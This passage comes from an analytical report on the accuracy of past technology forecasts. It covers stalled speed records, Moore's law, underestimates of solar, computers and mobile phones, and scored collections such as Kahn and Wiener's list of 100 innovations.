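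In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall makes a broader version of the argument, blaming regulation and a culture that turned against using more energy. Energy use per American stopped growing in the 1970s after a very long rise.

They are right about the ban, which limited speed even though the complaint was about noise. As a result, for half a century no manufacturer could win access to American overland routes by building a quieter aircraft. The FAA practically conceded this in its 2026 proposal. Hall's point about energy also fits Gabrielli and von Karman's results fairly well. If faster travel takes more energy, much cheaper energy would probably have made travel faster.

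But the ban can explain only why airliners stopped getting faster. It didn't apply to capsules returning from the Moon or to military aircraft, whose speed record also stalled, although air forces had plenty of money and cared much less about noise. Government control is also an unlikely cause of the slowdown, since governments had paid for most of the increase in speed. By Ammous's account, military jets set all the post-war records.

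Regulation also doesn't fully explain why airliners stopped getting faster. Supersonic flight over the Atlantic stayed legal, yet in 27 years no private company built an aircraft to compete with Concorde. Virgin's offer shows that someone thought old Concordes might make money, not that anyone would pay to develop new ones. According to Ammous, today's airliners fly at Mach 0.78 to 0.82 to save fuel, although many could go faster, and no regulator requires them to fly that slowly. If airlines won't pay for a few per cent more speed when their aircraft can already provide it, demand for twice the speed was probably limited to a small group of rich travellers.

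The comparison with cars doesn't support Ammous's argument much either. Manufacturers keep producing faster sports cars, but their owners drive on the same roads as everyone else, and the outright land speed record of 763 mph dates from 1997.

Regulation probably delayed a small supersonic industry by decades, but it is much less likely to have prevented a large one. Overture will be a fair test if it ever flies, because a private company is building it while the government is trying to help.

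### Distance kept rising

Ordinary travel kept growing after speed records stagnated. Jesse Ausubel and Cesare Marchetti, whose research is cited in the Breakthrough Institute's *The Need for Speed*, argued that people everywhere spend roughly an hour a day travelling, whatever vehicles they have. When faster transport becomes affordable, people go farther in the same hour, so the average distance depends on how many people can use fast vehicles and hardly at all on the speed of the fastest one.

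Someone who walks at 3 mph for an hour a day and then switches to a car that averages 30 mph travels ten times as far in the same time, without anyone setting a new speed record. One return flight a year totalling 3,650 miles adds another ten miles to the daily average. By the federal government's count, Americans drove about 1.1 trillion vehicle-miles in 1970 and 2.7 trillion in 2000. Per person, that is a rise from about 15 miles a day to about 27, excluding flying, which became much cheaper and more common over those years. These figures cover only one country and one kind of vehicle, but they rose while speed records did not.

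A forecaster in the 1960s would have been right to predict that people would travel much farther each day, mostly in kinds of vehicles that already existed.

### What a forecaster could have known in 1961

The physical limits were all known when Stine wrote. Besides the escape-velocity calculation, he could have used the equation linking a rocket's speed to its fuel, which dates from 1903. Gabrielli and von Karman had published their survey of vehicles 11 years earlier in *Mechanical Engineering*, which wasn't an obscure journal. Engineers also understood how air heats up at high speed, having designed supersonic aircraft and missile nose cones. Stine couldn't have predicted from this exactly when speed would level off, but he could have ruled out near-infinite speed by 1982.

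Some of the economic limits were visible in 1961. Anyone could have done the calculation about time on the ground, and people living near air bases already knew about sonic booms. But the government didn't run its main test of whether a city would tolerate regular booms until 1964, over Oklahoma City, and nobody in 1961 could have foreseen the ban or the oil prices of the 1970s. Even the airlines that ordered supersonic aircraft, which knew far more about their passengers than a rocket engineer did, were still badly wrong as late as 1969.

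Gabrielli and von Karman could calculate how much power speed requires, but they did not try to measure its value to people. They thought it impossible to find a general measure of that value and considered the question far beyond engineering.

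## Counterexamples: fast trends that continued as forecast

Four years after Stine extended his speed curve to infinity, the American chemist Gordon Moore extended a curve for electronics. Moore's forecast for the next ten years was nearly right, even though he had only five data points spanning six years, while Stine's failed completely with data going back to 2000 BC. Later forecasters of solar power, computers and mobile phones made the opposite mistake to Stine's by expecting slow growth or none. Their figures were too low by factors of about five to a few hundred.

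### Moore's five points

Moore ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which made integrated circuits, single pieces of silicon holding several transistors and other components. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) looked for the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip.

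The chips on Moore's graph had no names. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* describes how a museum curator identified them decades later.

| Year | Components | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | 1 | – |
| 1962 | 7 | 1.9-fold |
| 1963 | 18 | 2.6-fold |
| 1964 | 34 | 1.9-fold |
| 1965 | 58 | 1.7-fold |

Going from 1 to 58 components in six years takes almost six doublings, so Moore assumed a doubling every year and forecast 65,000 by 1975. He saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years.

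A more cautious reader could have read the same data as the start of an S-curve, because growth had slowed in each of the last two years. Extrapolating the latest rate would have given only about 12,000 components in 1975.

Moore's forecast had stronger support than its five data points, because he also checked what might stop the trend. Existing methods could fit a transistor into a square two-thousandths of an inch wide, so 65,000 components would need about a quarter of a square inch. Heat looked manageable because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. No law of physics limited the share of chips that could be made without defects. Moore's curve required "only the engineering effort", rather than an unknown breakthrough like the one Stine's curve depended on.

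According to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, chips went through nine doublings in those ten years, one fewer than forecast. The forecast was therefore about double the actual figure, which is very good for a predicted thousandfold increase.

### The 1975 revision

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into three parts. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed components about 32 times more densely. Together these explained a 640-fold increase. The total was about 65,000-fold, so another factor of about 100 had to come from what Moore called "cleverness", mainly designs that wasted less of the surface.

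Moore expected the first two trends to continue. But designers had nearly run out of wasted space, and he thought cleverer design could add at most another factor of four. Growth of 640-fold in 16 years means doubling every 1.7 years. Moore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the 1970s.

This forecast lasted much longer than the first. Chips held tens of billions of transistors by about 2019, which is roughly 29 doublings since 1965, or one every 22 months. EEJournal considers the original method of shrinking components on a flat chip to be finished. Extending Moore's 1965 rate to 2019 would have given about a billion billion components per chip, tens of millions of times too many. Moore owes much of his reputation to having limited his first forecast to ten years and then revised the rate.

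The forecast may also have helped to make itself true. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls it a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because the industry adopted it as a target. Kennedy's commitment did something similar for the Moon landing. NASA's planners also had a target for Mars, but without funding they did not meet it.

It is unclear whether chips were a defining technology of the era in 1965. Electronics certainly was, and by then the Apollo programme had bought about 200,000 of one Fairchild chip for its guidance computers. But in 1960 a trade magazine still described the industry as divided over whether standard modules were practical, and the public paid far more attention to the rockets than to the chips inside them.

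### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

Governments set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in the 1970s to coordinate their responses to energy crises. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* includes projections for every major energy source, and for about twenty years its projections for solar were far too low.

Energy Bulletin later described the projection from 2000, and the German broadcaster DW compared the 2010 projection with the results for 2017. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey gave the 2018 figure in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland gave the 2022 figure in pv magazine.

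| IEA projection | Projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 18 GW in total by 2020 | About 400 GW in total by 2017 |
| 2010 | Under 10 GW a year, and about 85 GW in total by 2017 | 98.9 GW in 2017 alone |
| 2018, main scenario | About 100 GW a year for two decades | 634 GW in 2025, by the IEA's count |
| 2022, net-zero scenario | A peak of 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 to 664 GW in 2025, depending on who counts |

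The net-zero scenario, in which the world cuts its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050, was meant to be ambitious. Installations reached roughly the scenario's peak rate 15 years early.

The IEA says its scenarios show what would follow from certain policies and are not forecasts, so an error may only mean that governments changed course. A critic quoted in pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) found this defence too convenient, since outsiders couldn't see how the model worked.

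Koomey makes a stronger objection, that the main scenario was inconsistent with its own assumptions. It assumed that governments would keep renewing their current policies. Annual installations had grown rapidly under those policies, yet the scenario had them stop growing at once. It also neglected costs. The cost of a solar panel has historically fallen by 20 to 25 per cent each time the total number produced doubles. At 100 GW a year, total capacity would have risen from 400 GW in 2017 to 2,400 GW twenty years later. That is about 2.6 doublings, enough to cut the cost roughly in half, but the scenario had buyers purchasing no more panels per year than before.

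Companies that did publish forecasts also expected solar to level off. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024. Installations in 2024 totaled 593 GW. BloombergNEF, a research firm, did better but admitted that its forecasts had almost always been close to the actual figure or well below it.

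The United Nations has made the same kind of error with falling birth rates, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* points out. UN forecasters kept expecting the decline in some countries to level off, but birth rates there kept falling.

By 2024 the IEA had changed its outlook and expected solar generation to quadruple by 2030 and become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033 (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). Total solar capacity passed 3,000 GW in early 2026, having tripled in four years, and solar supplied about 9 per cent of the world's electricity in 2025 (PVTIME, *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*), about the same share as nuclear power.

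### The 2026 fall in solar installations

The IEA expects 547 GW of new solar in 2026, 14 per cent less than in 2025, which would be the first decline in more than a decade (Øvrebø, 2026, *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*). BloombergNEF expects 556 GW, down from its August forecast of 649 GW.

China accounts for most of the drop. BloombergNEF expects it to install 243 GW, down from 383 GW the year before. Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) explains that Chinese developers used to receive fixed payments and must now compete in auctions. Midday oversupply has also become a problem in Asia, Brazil and Europe. Global growth had already slowed from 85 per cent in 2023 to 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025, based on figures in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026).

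Yearly installations grew by about 27 per cent a year between 2017 and 2025. Extending that rate by one year would have given about 840 GW for 2026, roughly 50 per cent too much. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030 and thought 3,000 GW possible in the 2030s. The IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, and BloombergNEF expects 658 GW. If they are right, the people who criticised the IEA as too cautious will have forecast too much growth.

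That is far from certain, because the IEA has wrongly projected a plateau many times. The fall in 2026 is well established, with only a month of the year left, but the slow growth afterwards is still a projection. Total capacity also keeps rising fast, since adding 547 GW to 3,000 GW is growth of 18 per cent.

### RCA's forecast for computers

In 1968 the American electronics company RCA, which then made computers, predicted that the United States might have as many as 220,000 computers by 2000. *Prediction Problems* (1989) gives an estimate of 45 million already in use in 1989, about 200 times RCA's figure.

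RCA's forecast was considered optimistic at the time. The country had 35,000 computers in 1967, according to History of Information's *35,000 Computers Are Operational in the United States*, so RCA was predicting a sixfold increase over 33 years, or less than 6 per cent a year. Computing was growing far faster. IBM's sales had risen 17-fold in the 15 years to 1967, or about 21 per cent a year, according to a *Business Week* account in History of Computer Communications.

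If RCA had applied the growth rate of IBM's sales to the number of computers, it would have forecast about 2.2 million computers for 1989 and 18 million for 2000. The 1989 figure is a twentieth of the actual number, but ten times what RCA forecast for 2000. The comparison is rough because sales and the number of machines can grow at different rates.

RCA reasoned from the computers it knew, which were large, expensive and difficult to operate. If it meant only such machines, its forecast was less absurd than the comparison with 45 million suggests, since most computers in 1989 were a different product. But others had already foreseen that product. Ware's *The Computer in Your Future* (1967), written at RAND, predicted small, powerful, inexpensive computers that were easy to use, and computing power as readily available as telephone service. Moore's article also mentioned home computers, as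 did the headline of *Year 2000*, a New Zealand Press Association report from August 1967.

Computing was clearly a defining technology of the era by 1968, when IBM had already overtaken U.S. Steel in size. The forecasters who expected the most from computing came closest to being right. They included Kahn and Wiener, who had a good record on electronics.

### Mobile phones

Motorola employed Marty Cooper, who invented the mobile phone in 1973, and in 1980 it probably knew more about mobile phones than any other company. It forecast 207,399 phones in ten major American markets for 2000. Time's *In 1980, Motorola Had No Idea Where the Phone Market Would Be* compares this with the 109 million users in the whole country that year. The comparison is a little unfair, since the forecast covered only ten markets, and it isn't clear whether Motorola meant sales or subscribers. But even if those markets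 had only a fifth of the users, the forecast was about a hundred times too low.

AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where engineers had invented the cellular system, predicted 900,000 American users by 2000. The industry already had an estimated 20 million users when Sisodia wrote about it in the mid-1990s.

The errors continued after mobile phones had become a large and obviously growing business. ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, collected forecasts from the trade press of 1991 and 1992. In one of them, a firm expected 1.9 million European subscribers to the new digital standard, GSM, by 1995, but there were more than 7 million by the middle of that year. According to RCR Wireless News, people in the American industry joked in late 1993 about their old forecasts while publishing new ones that were too low by just as much.

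Some of these forecasters had good reason to be cautious, because growth had been slowing. The American growth rate fell to 32 per cent in 1992, then rebounded to 46 per cent in 1993. Tim Kelly, in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, found a second surge like this in nearly every country. Germany moved from analogue to digital networks, Hong Kong relieved a shortage of capacity, the Philippines licensed new competitors who cut prices, and Swedish shops began selling handsets to ordinary households. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve in 1992 would have mistaken a temporary slowdown for a sign that growth was nearing its ceiling. The solar industry may be in a similar slowdown now, though nothing guarantees a second surge.

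### Were these era technologies?

| Case | Who expected fast growth | Who expected much less | Era technology at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1965 | Moore | Some of the industry around 1960; Moore forecast a slower rate in 1975 | Partly |
| Solar, 2000–2019 | Renewable-energy researchers | IEA, Wood Mackenzie and, less so, BloombergNEF | Not in 2000, arguably by the late 2010s |
| Computers, 1967–68 | Ware, Kahn and Wiener | RCA | Yes |
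| Mobile phones, 1980–93 | Watkins in 1900, without numbers | Motorola, AT&T and most analysts | Not in 1980, probably by 1993 |

Computers are the only clear case of an era's defining technology going further than a prominent forecaster expected. Solar in 2000 and mobile phones in 1980 were minor industries, so the worst errors about them aren't evidence for trusting the most conspicuous technology. Those errors may even support the critics' claim about missed technologies. DW reports complaints that the IEA was unrealistically optimistic about nuclear power, the defining technology of the agency's founding years, while it was underestimating solar.

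All four are also famous because the outcome surprised people. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* adds cars and railways to the list of underestimated technologies, but still accepts that technology forecasts are generally far too optimistic.

### Falling costs

Several writers have suggested signs that could distinguish a lasting trend from one about to stall. The best known is falling cost. As a product gets cheaper, more people buy it, and the larger output makes it cheaper still. Moore built his forecast on the cost per component, and Time blames Motorola's error partly on a failure to foresee that mass production would lower prices. Kizhakedath (2026) reports in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010* that the cost of installing solar power has fallen by 88 per cent since 2010.

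But solar also shows that falling costs widen demand only as long as the product keeps enough of its value. The cost of large solar projects fell for the fifteenth year running in 2025, and then installations dropped. Solar panels in one region all produce most of their power around midday, so each new one lowers the price paid for power from the rest.

A forecaster also has to know in advance that costs will fall. Reactor manufacturers in the 1960s expected their costs to fall as they gained experience, but American reactors became much more expensive.

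### Physical room for improvement

Trends may also last when they are still far from physical limits. In 1975 the lines on a chip were five micrometres wide, and Moore expected no basic problem until they reached one micrometre or less. By contrast, crewed spacecraft in 1961 were already flying at close to the speed of a return from the Moon.

Yet speed had far more room to grow than chips did, if physics sets the limit. Apollo 10 travelled at about 1/27,000 of the speed of light. People stopped going faster because they had nowhere to go that justified the cost, and forecasters could not have learned that by calculating physical limits.

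A limit on how much a product can improve is a poor guide to how many people will buy it. Ordinary solar panels already turn about a fifth of the sunlight they receive into electricity, so they could never become more than five times as efficient. Yearly installations still grew almost sevenfold between 2017 and 2025, mostly because factories made more panels.

### Information against energy

The technology writer Kevin Kelly instead distinguishes technologies based on information from those based on energy. In The Technium's *Plateau of Progress*, he discusses a chart in which the top speed of human vehicles climbs for two centuries and then levels off. He observes that most of the curves that keep doubling are for information technologies. Energy technologies, in which he includes transport, solar power and batteries, generally don't double nearly as fast.

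There is a good physical reason to expect such a difference. Engineers can store the same information in ever less silicon, but a passenger still weighs the same and takes as much energy to accelerate.

Two of Kelly's three examples, solar power and batteries, have since grown fast enough to weaken his argument. Solar capacity tripled in the four years to early 2026, doubling every two and a half years, which is not much slower than Moore's revised rate for chips. Batteries were the fastest-growing technology in the power sector in 2025, and the roughly 110 GW added that year exceeded the most gas capacity ever added in one year, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*. These figures count how much people installed, whereas Moore's count measures what a single chip contains, so Kelly's division may still hold for the performance of one device.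 But it is a poor guide to how widely a technology will spread. AT&T's picture telephone was an information technology, and it failed to spread for decades.

### Small units in large numbers

Koomey bases his argument about solar on mass production. Factories make panels by the million, and every batch is a chance to find a cheaper method. The same is true of chips and phones. Reactors and supersonic airliners were huge, and their makers built too few of them to learn much from one to the next.

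This explanation fits more of the cases than the others do, but not all of them. Telepoint, a cheap cordless phone that worked near public base stations, was a small device suited to mass production, but Tim Kelly notes that it failed in the United Kingdom while doing well in Hong Kong and Singapore. He takes this as a warning to consider what consumers want and the peculiarities of each country.

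The rule of sorting technologies by unit size would also have misled RCA. In 1968 computers were large, costly machines that companies bought in the thousands, so the rule would have grouped them with reactors. They became small and numerous only later, because of the chips Moore had described three years before RCA's forecast.

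## Scored collections of past forecasts

Several researchers have scored large collections of old technology forecasts, and most found that fewer than half came true. None set out to test whether forecasts about the defining technology of their era did worse than the rest. Some of the collections can still help answer this because they cover many subjects. The most useful is the list of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener published in 1967, when both computing and spaceflight were prominent.

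### American predictions from 1890 to 1940

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Wise sorted the predictions into 18 areas of technology. According to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, in *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, the results ranged from 18 per cent correct for housing to 78 per cent for new materials, though these were small samples of 22 and 18 forecasts. The median area was 45 per cent correct, and half of the areas fell between 38 and 51 per cent, so accuracy usually varied only modestly by subject.

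Wise found no relation between forecasters' accuracy and their expertise in the particular subject, and at best a weak one between accuracy and general technical expertise. If absorption in a technology spoiled people's judgement of it, specialists should have done worse than outsiders when forecasting their own field.

Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change, so forecasters of that period would not have improved much by expecting less change. Predictions about the effects of technology did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Bellamy's novel fits this pattern, since it was right about electrical homes but wrong about equal wages.

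### How the scoring rule affects the score

Later studies report hit rates from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of the difference comes from what the judges counted as a success. Fye and colleagues, who examined about 300 technology forecasts for the US Defense Department, allowed the predicted date to be off by up to 30 per cent of the forecast's length, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, give the hit rates as 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14 per cent for longer ones.

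Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same rule to 435 forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft. About 35 per cent succeeded. A 1964 RAND Corporation study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer did much worse, with only 10 or 11 of its 61 forecasts succeeding, depending on which of Mullins's tables is right. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions separately over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think.

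The RAND panel predicted some events too early and others too late. About two-thirds of the events it predicted had not happened when Mullins checked, but those that did happen came about six years earlier, on average, than the panel expected. A few of the failures are odd. For example, the panel predicted that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in service since 1942. Under Mullins's rule, an event that happens 42 years early counts as a miss.

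Japanese surveys of experts did only slightly better. Rantanen (2007) reports that Japan's Science and Technology Agency later checked two of them and found that 26 per cent of the topics in the 1970–71 survey and 21 per cent of those in the 1976 survey had come about.

Schnaars found in *Megamistakes* that about 20 per cent of the forecasts he examined were correct, according to *Flawed Forecasts*, a 1989 review of the book in The Christian Science Monitor. His sources were dozens of studies, including Kahn and Wiener's book, a 1966 forecast by the engineering company TRW, and articles in business magazines. Many of the forecasts included sales figures, so a product had to sell as well as work. Schnaars also judged some forecasts early, since the innovations Kahn and Wiener predicted still had eleven years to appear.

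Kott and Perconti used the most generous test. They collected 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior civilian scientists working for the US Army judged whether each technology existed, with at least four rating each forecast. A technology counted if any country had a fully tested prototype, or if anyone sold it or used it, even experimentally, and the judges could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76. It would have been lower if the test had required wide adoption by armies.

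| Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under 50% |
| RAND panel, 1964 | Right date, within 30% of the forecast's length | 16–18% of 61 |
| Japanese surveys, 1970–71 and 1976 | Realised when the agency checked | 26% of 588 and 21% of 549 |
| Forecasts in *Megamistakes* | Accurate by 1989, often including sales | About 20% |
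| Fye and colleagues' collection | Right date, within 30% of the forecast's length | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Military technologies for 2020 | Available somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

### What a guess would score

A hit rate means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. Mullins tried to supply one by working out how often a random guess would succeed. The calculation assumes that the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. For a forecast t years ahead, the 30 per cent rule accepts a window of 1 + 0.6t years, so

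chance of a lucky guess = (1 + 0.6t) ÷ 59

This averages 21 per cent over forecasts of 1 to 36 years. The RAND panel scored lower, though the gap is small enough to be due to chance.

Short forecasts beat guessing by much more than long ones did, which the average does not show. A guess succeeds 12 per cent of the time at ten years, where the window is 7 years wide, and 35 per cent of the time at thirty-three years, where it is almost 21 years wide. Mullins found that forecasts of ten years and forecasts of more than twenty years had nearly the same hit rate, 34 and 37 per cent, and concluded that neither was more accurate. But the ten-year forecasts succeeded almost three times as often as guesses, and the longest ones only slightly more often. Mullins also scored 32 forecasts from Kahn and Wiener's book, including some about population and the labour force. Twelve of them succeeded, or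 38 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for a guess at the same distance.

This baseline is probably too demanding for forecasts of inventions. The imaginary guesser already knows that the event will happen within the 59 years, but nobody knew that about human hibernation. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the study, did not find the baseline convincing. He would have preferred a poll of educated people from the year of the forecast, or a simple extension of the trend at the time, but such comparisons rarely exist.

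Forecasters can also raise their scores by predicting what won't happen. Kott and Perconti describe a 1981 study of mental health care with 18 scenarios, nine that the forecasters expected and nine that they did not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 judgements (72 per cent) had proved right. That score is far higher than RAND's, but half of the judgements required only that things stay as they were.

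### Four verdicts on Kahn and Wiener's list

Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate the 100 innovations independently on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good prediction that had come true, a 3 "not yet", a 4 "just wrong", and a 5 "What were they thinking?" Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that an item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and that about 45 per cent of the items met this threshold. The cut-off is strict and slightly odd, because a single 3 disqualifies an item that the other seven judges all rated 2.

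The panel's four highest-rated forecasts were cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and a long list of uses for lasers. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for short periods, human hibernation for long periods, nuclear explosives for mining and other purposes, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Other people have scored the same list and reached different totals. The futurist Andy Hines, who had expected a better result, graded it himself, by his own account toughly, and found that 49 per cent had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25 per cent had come close. Rantanen counted only about 20 of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts as correct and the other 80 as failed or unclear.

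Albright's judges ranked the laser item among the best four of the hundred, because by 2000 lasers were reading discs, cutting metal and carrying telephone calls. Rantanen rejected it because people used lasers less than the forecast implied. The item also lists power transmission and weapons, so a judge who wants every part to come true could also reject it. Both verdicts are defensible, and a list full of such items can score anywhere from 20 to 74 per cent without anyone making a factual error.

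Kahn and Wiener said roughly how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible opinion supported the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65 per cent, but rejects it because the book also lists 25 less likely possibilities, described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, each should have had a probability above 83 per cent.

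On that reading, they expected at least 83 of the 100 forecasts to come true, and about 45 did. That makes them more overconfident than untrained people usually are on general-knowledge questions. When such people claim to be 90 per cent sure, they are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

### Computing did better than other fields

Their overconfidence varied widely by field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright divided the list into nine fields, and only computers and communication scored above 50 per cent, at about 80. The other fields included aerospace, defence, health, materials, and infrastructure and transport.

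Kahn and Wiener said that nearly everything on their list was very likely, so their hit rates can be compared fairly across fields. Otherwise, a field could have a poor hit rate just because the forecasters were bolder about it. Their hit rate was perhaps 10 or 15 percentage points below their stated confidence in computing and communication, and 40 or more points below it everywhere else.

Military forecasts show a similar split. Kott and Perconti compared 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors, command systems and electronic warfare, with 43 about weapons, vehicles and armour. The information forecasts scored 0.87 on average and the physical ones 0.65, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. Information technology was at least as prominent in the 1990s as in 1967, so this is a second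 case in which forecasts about an era technology were more accurate than the rest. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but they could not explain the difference from their data.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, so forecasters could see the trend and rely on it. Kott and Perconti quote this explanation but consider the reasons far from obvious. It may also matter that computing forecasts often describe a use rather than a machine. Computers of any size could fulfill the forecast of "pervasive business use of computers", but a forecast of individual flying platforms requires a particular kind of machine to work.

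Forecasts about computers were not always accurate, however. Luu checked the predictions of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected exponential progress in computing to transform nearly everything else, including human lifespans. Luu found 7 per cent of them correct, while an article praising Kurzweil had cited the same list and put the figure at 86 per cent. Even if Luu judged very strictly, Kurzweil seems to have made the error that the critics describe. He assumed that other fields would keep up with computers, whereas Kahn and Wiener mostly predicted what computers themselves would do.

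### The list counted by field

Albright's fields don't separate spaceflight from aircraft, or nuclear energy from other infrastructure. The following count of the 100 innovations, which is this report's own, separates them. Each innovation is counted once, in the field of its main subject. A forecast counts as true if the main part of the innovation was in ordinary use in at least one rich country by the end of 2000. It counts as partly true if only some of the innovation was in use, or if people used it only on a small scale.

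| Field | Item numbers | Came true | Partly | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | 26, 27, 77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Space | 51, 52, 68, 78, 99 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Transport | 5, 10, 12, 56, 69, 93, 94 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Computing | 20, 28, 29, 57, 74, 75, 76, 84, 86 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Communication and recording | 24, 70, 71, 72, 81, 82, 83, 88, 90 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

The nuclear success is the widespread use of reactors for power. The transport successes are new kinds of aircraft (including giant jets), new kinds of cargo ship, and cheap worldwide travel and freight. The two partial successes in space are permanent stations and recoverable boosters. A crew moved into the International Space Station in November 2000, but nobody lived on the Moon. The shuttle had recoverable boosters but did not make launches cheap.

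Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 items covers many fields. Nuclear energy and space together account for 8 items and computing for 9. Together with transport and communication, they make up a third of the list. The rest covers subjects such as drugs, materials, food, education and the weather. The critics' claim that forecasts deal mostly with the defining technology of their era does not fit this list, the best known of the 1960s.

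Whether the list shows a special error about the era's technology depends on which technology defined the era. If it was nuclear energy or spaceflight, the critics have some support, because only one of those 8 items fully came true. If each item had a 45 per cent chance, one or none would come true about one time in sixteen. If the defining technology was computing, the critics are wrong, since 6 of the 9 computing items came true and the others partly did. Counting all three as era technologies gives 7 out of 17, or 41 per cent, close to the panel's 45 per cent for the whole list.

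Nuclear energy, space and transport together had 4 successes out of 15, or 27 per cent. As a rough comparison, if the panel's total of 45 is right and 17 of the 33 items in the table came true, the 67 items outside the table produced about 28 successes, or 42 per cent. The physical technologies that excited people in the 1960s therefore seem to have done somewhat worse than drugs, materials and the rest. But a more lenient judge could easily count two of the five partial successes as full ones, which would make the two rates almost equal.

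The scores also depend on how the forecasts are classified. The table lists satellite television under communication because its main purpose is broadcasting. Moving it to space would raise that category's score from none out of five to one out of six. Transport is also an awkward group, because its successes were bigger or cheaper versions of ships and aircraft that already existed in 1967, while its clearest failures, personal flying platforms and cheap travel without roads, required new machines.

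### Vague wording and easy forecasts

The nuclear forecast counts as a success because reactors were in widespread use by 2000, but its vague wording hides a large error. Kahn and Wiener's book greatly overestimated nuclear capacity when it gave numbers. Muehlhauser's list of precisely worded forecasts includes one from 1967 that installed power in the European Economic Community would grow a hundredfold, from 3,700 megawatts in 1970 to 370,000 in 2000. The starting figure is so low that it must refer to nuclear plants. The forecast for the Community's six countries is slightly higher than the whole world's nuclear capacity at the end of 2000.

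One book therefore contains a nuclear forecast that came true and another that was far too high. The first counts as a success in a hit rate because "widespread" sets no upper limit. Forecasters who extrapolate the technology of their era err mainly in degree, and a list of innovations without quantities can reveal that error only when the technology fails to appear at all. Such lists probably overstate the accuracy of atomic-age forecasters. They may also overstate the accuracy of computing forecasts, though people have usually used computers more than the forecasts required.

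Easy forecasts can also make a field's record look better than it is. In Mullins's study, 34 of the 65 forecasts from two mid-1970s NASA reports succeeded, compared with about a third of those from the other documents. This suggests that people absorbed in spaceflight forecast it rather well, but one of the successes was that the space programme would collect more data between 1975 and 2000 than it had in 1974, which was hardly in doubt. The same report also forecast reusable heavy rockets that land vertically, which did not exist by 2000. They existed by 2018, but Mullins still marked the forecast as a failure that year because they had not yet made launches cheap.

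Judges also have to guess what the forecaster meant. After Karnofsky published the scores of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, readers argued over individual verdicts. Heinlein had written in 1949 that space travel was much less than fifty years away. The scorers marked this wrong, and a reader protested that Sputnik flew only eight years later. One of the scorers replied that the passage was about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant space travel for ordinary people. The scorers had also credited Heinlein with predicting that a continental radar network would automatically control all aircraft. When the reader objected, they changed the verdict to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was completely wrong. Both disputes concern flight, so a score for forecasts about the defining technology of the 1950s could depend heavily on such judgments.

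### Technologies that nobody listed

None of these studies counts the technologies that forecasters missed, so their hit rates are not evidence for or against the critics' claim about missed technologies. Kott and Perconti consider this omission a profound limitation, because failing to foresee a technology can be just as serious as predicting one that never arrives.

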